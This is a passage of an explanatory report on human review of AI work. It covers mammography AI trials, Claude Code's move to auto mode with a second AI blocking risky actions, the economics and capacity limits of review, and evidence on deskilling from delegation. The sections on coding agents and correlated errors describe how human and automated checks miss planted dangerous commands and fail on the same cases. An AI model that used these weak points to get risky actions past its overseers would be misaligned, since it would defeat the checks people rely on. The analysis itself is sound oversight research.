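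England's new trial of one reader instead of two has a budget of £10 million and will run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will include more than six times as many women as MASAI, so it could give a much more precise answer about interval cancers.

### Coding agents: from approving to interrupting

Software developers who use AI agents are changing the division of work themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, which by default asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

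Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic suggests that people move from checking every step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how many errors the users catch. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who go on to use the product hundreds of times may also have differed from other users at the start.

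Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. The agent partly made up for the lighter oversight by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

By August 2026, Anthropic had stopped relying on Claude Code users to approve every action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Under the new default, a second AI reviews the first, blocking risky actions and letting the rest go ahead. The first AI therefore doesn't act entirely alone, but the user no longer has to give most routine approvals.

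Most requests are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure what people missed, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

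Those testers worked in a test environment, so a destroyed file would have mattered little to them. In the effort model, their λ was close to zero, and developers working on their own projects may well be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product works. Still, the gap was 75 points, so people could do much better and remain behind the automated check.

People paid more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind, but with a plan, the user answers one meaningful question instead of 100 small ones. As agents improve, human review may be more useful for plans than for individual permission requests.

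### Rare and irreversible losses

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, however large the loss it causes. In the three-band calculation, with the reviewer bearing half the loss and the other costs unchanged, review beats the AI alone when εL, the AI's error rate times the loss per error, is above about 3.65. That requires an error rate of at least 3.7% when the loss per error is 100, but only about one in 2,700 when it is 10,000.

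However, no ordinary reviewer bears half of a loss of 10,000. Suppose the most a reviewer can lose is 50 and the AI errs on 0.1% of cases. Leaving the work to the AI costs 10 per case, while a full check would cost only 5.5. But the level of effort that is best for the reviewer is only 0.005, which prevents an average loss of 0.05 per case, less than the cost of sending the case. A bonus for catching planted errors could make the check worth the reviewer's effort.

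An organisation can also select cases by how much harm an error could do. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents appeared irreversible; one example is sending an email to a customer. A person who reviewed only those would see eight actions in every thousand. The selection would be imperfect, because an AI judged which actions were irreversible and a reversible mistake can still do serious harm. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems even when the automated check is on.

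### Errors that come together

The value of a second check depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the automated check also stopped, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught two or three times as many of the commands the automated check missed.

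The fact-checking experiment had a milder version of this problem. People's judgements were weakly correlated with the AI's, and the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people. The correlation would presumably be stronger for a reviewer who uses the same sources as the AI or asks a similar chatbot for help.

The AI's errors can also be correlated with one another. When 100 people process claims, one person's misunderstanding affects about 1% of them, whereas a single fault in an AI that processes them all can affect every claim of a certain type. The average error rate may be the same, but the organisation will see few errors in most months and a large number in one.

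Reviewing a small random sample helps with this, even if no single review is worth doing on its own. Suppose an update makes the AI wrong on a fifth of one type of claim. A reviewer who catches half the errors would have a 96% chance of finding at least one among 30 randomly chosen claims of that type. Finding one would also protect all the later claims, a benefit that is missed when each review is judged only by the case it covers.

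### When conditions change

An AI's accuracy at one place and time may not hold at another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%. When the researchers connected the AI to 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new scans differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset its thresholds. A programme that had adopted the old thresholds with no human reading would have had trouble noticing that they no longer fit.

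Sometimes the AI produces no answer. In the GEMINI study at NHS Grampian in Scotland, an old software fault kept the scans of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and its exclusion rules kept it from reading those of another 1,260 (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Together, these were 36% of the women with eligible scans. The health service could carry on because radiologists were there to read the scans. A service that had cut its staff to match the AI's average performance would have faced a backlog.

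### How many cases reviewers can take

The earlier formulas treat the cost of a review as fixed, but in a busy office each review also delays another case. If a team can check 100 outputs a day and the AI's production rises from 500 a day to 5,000, the share the team can check falls from 20% to 2%. Production often grows like this when the AI improves. The organisation then has to review only the cases where an hour of checking prevents the most harm, even though many of the others would be worth checking too.

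One response is to have another AI screen the work before people see it. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) shows that whether this helps depends on what is in short supply. Suppose 80 of every 100 outputs are correct. The screening AI sends back 15 of the 20 wrong outputs and, by mistake, 8 of the correct ones. People then see 77 outputs, 72 of them correct.

If reviewers are the bottleneck, screening helps because they approve about 94% of what they see instead of 80%, so the same team finishes 17% more work. If the AI producing the work is the bottleneck, screening hurts because reviewers end up approving only 72 of every 100 outputs it produces instead of 80. Lin and Zhang find that an organisation with this second bottleneck should screen less even when the screening AI is idle. When reviewers have plenty of time, it should skip screening and send them everything.

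### Decisions that a person must answer for

Some reviews exist because somebody has to take responsibility. Lin and Zhang give as examples auditors verifying financial reports and clinicians signing off medical summaries before the summaries enter a patient's record. A patient who disputes a diagnosis needs someone who can explain it and has the power to change it, however accurate the AI becomes.

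But accountability can reduce accuracy, and organisations should work out by how much. On the fact-checking estimates, requiring people to decide every statement would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0% with Sol. That loss may be acceptable in a criminal trial but probably isn't in sorting post. A patient gains very little from the signature of somebody who had no time to look at the case.

People can sometimes be responsible for an AI's decisions without deciding each case themselves before the decision takes effect. A named manager could answer for the thresholds, the random checks and the decision to keep using the AI, while anyone affected could appeal to a person who would look at the case afresh. This works best when errors are reversible and the people affected can recognise them. A woman whose scan the AI has wrongly cleared, for example, is unlikely to appeal because she doesn't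 know about the error.

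## How repeated delegation changes human skill

The calculations so far assume that people's ability stays constant as the AI improves, but someone who hands work to an AI gets less practice at it. Lost skill may take months to rebuild, while a reviewer who has been checking lightly can go back to checking carefully the next day. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model how skill and delegation affect each other over many tasks in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*.

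### The model of skill and delegation

A person faces a long series of similar tasks and gets feedback on the results. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the situation: θ is the person's skill, θₐ is the AI's skill, and p is the share of tasks the person delegates. The expected loss on a task is the square of the gap between perfect skill and the skill of whoever does it, so a person with a skill of 0.8 loses 0.2² = 0.04 per task. Skill and delegation change at the rates

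dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning from practice, which is larger when people do more of the tasks themselves and when they have more left to learn. Δpθ represents skill decay, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and with the amount of skill people have to lose. Δ sets the strength of decay relative to learning.

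The bracket in the second equation is the person's expected loss minus the AI's. Delegation rises when the AI does better and falls when the person does better, and κ sets how fast. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1 and slow their change near either end.

If an employer or teacher fixes p, only the first equation matters. Skill then settles where learning and decay cancel out:

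θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp).

With Δ = 2, delegating 30% of tasks leads to a skill of 0.54, and delegating 40% leads to 0.43. The person's starting skill makes no difference in the long run.

If the person adjusts p, the two stable outcomes are that they reach full skill and delegate nothing, or that they delegate everything and lose the skill entirely.

Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5, and a person with the same skill starts by delegating 30% of tasks. Doing the other 70% can support a skill of 0.54, so the person overtakes the AI, delegates less and improves further. If the same person starts by delegating 40%, their skill drops below the AI's, so they delegate more and practise less until they delegate everything. A person who starts at 30% with a skill of 0.4 also ends up delegating everything, because the AI is already ahead and delegation rises before practice can close the gap.

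A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. People with more skill can delegate more without crossing it, so beginners are the most vulnerable. The boundary contains a balance point where the person is exactly as good as the AI and practises just enough to maintain that skill. This balance is unstable, so almost any disturbance sends the person towards one outcome or the other.

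The next table shows how the balance point moves as the AI improves, with Δ = 2. The score is 100% minus the expected loss. The last column gives how long a beginner with a skill of 0.3 would need to practise without the AI to match it, in the model's arbitrary units.

| AI skill | Delegation at the balance point | Score if the AI does everything | Time for a beginner to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
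| 0.5 | 0.33 | 75% | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 96% | 5.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 99.75% | 22.4 |

A better AI enlarges the low-skill region because people have to become more skilled before they prefer their own work to the AI's, and because higher skill takes more practice to maintain. To match an AI at 0.95, a person would have to do 97% of the tasks themselves. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, at every level of starting skill, a better AI never increases how much a person can delegate at the start and still recover.

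### Better at first, worse later

Suppose a beginner with a skill of 0.3 starts by delegating half their tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.8. With Δ = 2 and κ = 3, the equations give these results:

| Time | Share delegated | Skill with AI | Score with AI | Skill without AI | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.30 | 73.5% | 0.30 | 51.0% |
| 2 | 95% | 0.21 | 93.2% | 0.57 | 81.3% |
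| 5 | 100% | 0.10 | 96.0% | 0.77 | 94.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.05 | 96.0% | 0.88 | 98.6% |

For more than half of this period, the person with AI scores higher, so the AI appears to be helping. The person without AI moves ahead at about time 5.8 and stays ahead. By then, the person with AI has lost most of the skill they started with, and their score depends entirely on the AI. Even people who reach full skill while using the AI take longer to do so than they would have without it.

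This reversal depends heavily on the assumption that practice eventually makes anyone perfect. If practice could take a person only to 0.7, they would never catch up with an AI at 0.8, and delegating everything would always give the better score. The long-run loss of performance in the model may therefore never occur for tasks on which AI already outperforms the best specialists.

The model also assumes that people judge the AI by its present results, ignoring the value of keeping their own skill, and that delegated tasks teach them nothing. If people do learn from the AI's answers, they keep some skill even when they delegate everything. When this learning is half as strong as skill decay, they would keep a skill of 0.27 alongside an AI at 0.8. Huang and Vishnoi still find two outcomes in this version, and in simulations with random feedback or several skills. They present the model as a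 qualitative account and haven't fitted it to real people.

The table of balance points also shows that a better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely, but that this outcome lowers performance less as long as the AI is working. With an AI at 0.95, someone who delegates everything scores at most a quarter of a percentage point less than a perfect person would. The main danger then comes when the AI fails or isn't available.

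### Do people polarise?

Researchers who followed 875 store managers found a split like the one in the model. Managers who recognised what the AI could do became willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its role. The researchers inferred this willingness from the managers' decisions, using a statistical method that estimates hidden states from behaviour. They also found that managers' assessment of the AI affected their willingness to delegate, which then affected how they assessed it.

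These results support the idea behind the second equation, that people adjust their delegation to the performance they see. They provide little evidence about the first, because they concern managers' willingness to delegate and not what managers could do alone. Managers who were more willing to delegate also tended to perform better. That could be the early gain in the model, or delegation may have been the right choice for those stores. The split could also occur without any change in skill, since managers who seldom use an AI have few chances to discover that it has improved.

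### Evidence that existing skill declines

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting adenomas. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor used the AI. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after.

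The share of unaided colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0089), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to work alone.

The doctors are unlikely to have lost skill through lack of practice, because they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, and three months is a short time in which to forget something learned over decades. It seems more likely that they grew used to the AI's prompts and paid less attention on days without them. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest,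 so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it, both lower than the 28.4% they had found without AI a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become less effective both with and without AI, or something else, such as the mix of patients, had lowered both rates. If AI use does weaken unaided work, a trial in which the same doctors work with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit, because it will compare the 25.3% with the weakened 22.4% rather than the earlier 28.4%.

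A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested whether any loss of skill lasts. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
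|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In Norway, AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither they nor experienced doctors did reliably better or worse after losing it than before they had it. In Poland, doctors' odds of finding a polyp without AI were 31% lower after AI was introduced. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with a lasting fall of at most 24%. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. However, the experienced Norwegians got no clear benefit from the AI and may not have relied on it much.

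A longer study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline. The 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that the study followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at finding them without AI, and the others stayed about the same. But the research team included developers of the AI, and the doctors may have improved over the three years for reasons other than using it.

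Older automation gives a clearer example of forgetting. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes a study of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, many could no longer do certain routine tasks. Their decade of almost complete delegation is much closer to the model's low-skill outcome than three months of alternating days.

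### Evidence that people learn less

Most of the randomised studies concern people who are still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones. A student who never learned to solve an equation hasn't lost a skill, but will be as unable to check an AI's answer as someone who has forgotten how.

In a trial led by Hamsa Bastani, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor based on GPT-4. Fan reports that students with an ordinary version did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students who had practised without AI.

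Anthropic's researchers found a similar pattern in a trial with 52 software engineers, who had to complete a task using a code library that was new to them. Engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't, according to Qazinform. The AI users had most trouble with questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which they would need to do when reviewing AI-written code. They also weren't significantly faster at the task.

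*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, among 55 students, 85% of those who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 48% of those who used AI. On one task, the students without AI took nearly twice as long, so they may have remembered more simply because they spent more time with the code.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly assigned 354 people to solve 15 fraction problems either with no help or with GPT-5 available for the first 12. People who had used the AI did worse on the last three problems and persisted less. This could reflect lost skill, since many of them had presumably learned fractions at school. But a gap within one session could also come from lower motivation or missed practice, because the other group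 had just worked through 12 problems unaided and seen the correct solution after each mistake.

The effects can outlast a session. Fan cites a study of 120 people in which those with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, which raised those participants' later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who asked the AI to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the AI.

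How people use the AI therefore seems to matter more than whether they have it. But participants chose how to use it, and the keener learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) has the same problem. It varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles, and people asked more when help cost less. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, but they may have been weaker solvers to begin with. People's scores with AI also overstated how well they would do alone, so a coordinator who uses assisted work to judge whether someone can take over a case will overestimate their ability.

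Together, the trials are good evidence that getting answers from an AI can reduce learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) rightly cautions that brief experiments don't establish lasting skill loss. The accountants' case is the best evidence that skills decay through disuse, while the Polish doctors' results show at most that unaided performance can drop while people are using AI. No study has yet regularly tested the same people's unaided skill for long enough to show the two diverging paths in the model.

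### How much practice is enough?

To prevent the low-skill outcome, an employer can limit delegation by scheduling some unaided work. The formula for fixed delegation then gives the skill people will keep. If they do one task in five themselves, they keep a skill of 0.11 when Δ = 2 and 0.71 when Δ = 0.1. The right amount of practice therefore depends on how quickly the skill decays, and copying another profession's schedule could be wasteful or dangerous. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate Δ from repeated tests of unaided work, but they illustrate the method only with synthetic data.

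Practice also adds to the cost. In the earlier example, a person alone cost 5.40 per case and an AI with a 1% error rate cost 1.00, so doing one case in 20 by hand would add 0.22 to the average cost. Most of that increase can be avoided if the person decides before seeing the AI's answer, because the AI can still catch their mistakes. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* lists this among several proposals for doctors, along with making them justify accepting the AI's advice. It notes that no clinical trial has shown that any of these measures prevents deskilling.

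Slower changes in reliance (a lower κ in the model) would help some people and hurt others. People who are less skilled than the AI would have more time to learn before they delegate everything. But people who are better than the AI and already delegate heavily would take longer to return to doing the work themselves, and may lose their advantage before they do. Huang and Vishnoi propose a one-sided version in which people cut their reliance faster whenever they outperform the AI, but don't increase it any faster when the AI is ahead. This avoids the delay for skilled people but doesn't help beginners, because they don't outperform the AI yet.

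A beginner needs some other reason to practise. One option is to add a penalty for delegating that reflects the future value of skill. Adding 0.05 to the loss on each delegated task would make an AI with a skill of 0.8 only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.7, and would raise delegation at the balance point from 11% to 18%. A teacher could get a similar effect by penalising any AI-written work they detect. Both measures sacrifice some performance now, so they make more sense in training than in an emergency department.

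Training can also focus on the cases where the AI fails. People who will mainly review AI output need practice at recognising its errors, and ordinary work provides less of this as the errors become rarer. Planted errors, like those used to test reviewers, could provide that practice if someone explains the ones they miss. In endoscopy, the European professional society's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers what doctors should know before adopting AI and how they should maintain their competence afterwards. It is based on a formal expert consensus process, so it is a reasonable place to start, but it does not show that the training works.

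### When a skill can be let go

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that some lost skills aren't worth saving. Many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart as their predecessors did in the 18th century, before the stethoscope was invented, but patients are no worse off. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replies that AI is different because its performance can change over time, so it needs long-term human supervision.

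Surgeons still needed to know how to open an abdomen until keyhole and robotic techniques could handle both routine operations and many of the complications. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in the new techniques wouldn't know how to do this if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to.

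When AI does a task, people can let the skill behind it lapse only if nobody needs it to review the AI's output, take over when the AI is unavailable, or train successors to do either. VietNamNet cites an experiment on reviewing in which doctors read mammograms with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. The least experienced doctors read 20% of them correctly, and the most experienced 46%. An organisation that relies on people to review AI output can't assume that checking an answer takes much less skill than producing one.

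Taking over from an AI may require more skill than reviewing its output. When the screening AI at NHS Grampian produced no result, for example, radiologists had to read the scans unaided. A second AI could be the backup instead, if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because experienced staff can keep a service running for years after newcomers have stopped learning the work. Fan notes that economists have begun to model how automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors pick up practical knowledge, and that in early studies, firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors.

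An organisation doesn't need to preserve every skill in every employee. If the AI is almost always available, a small group that practises often may provide better cover than a large one that practises occasionally. The group has to be large enough to handle the work that would arrive during an outage, and it has to keep taking on trainees.
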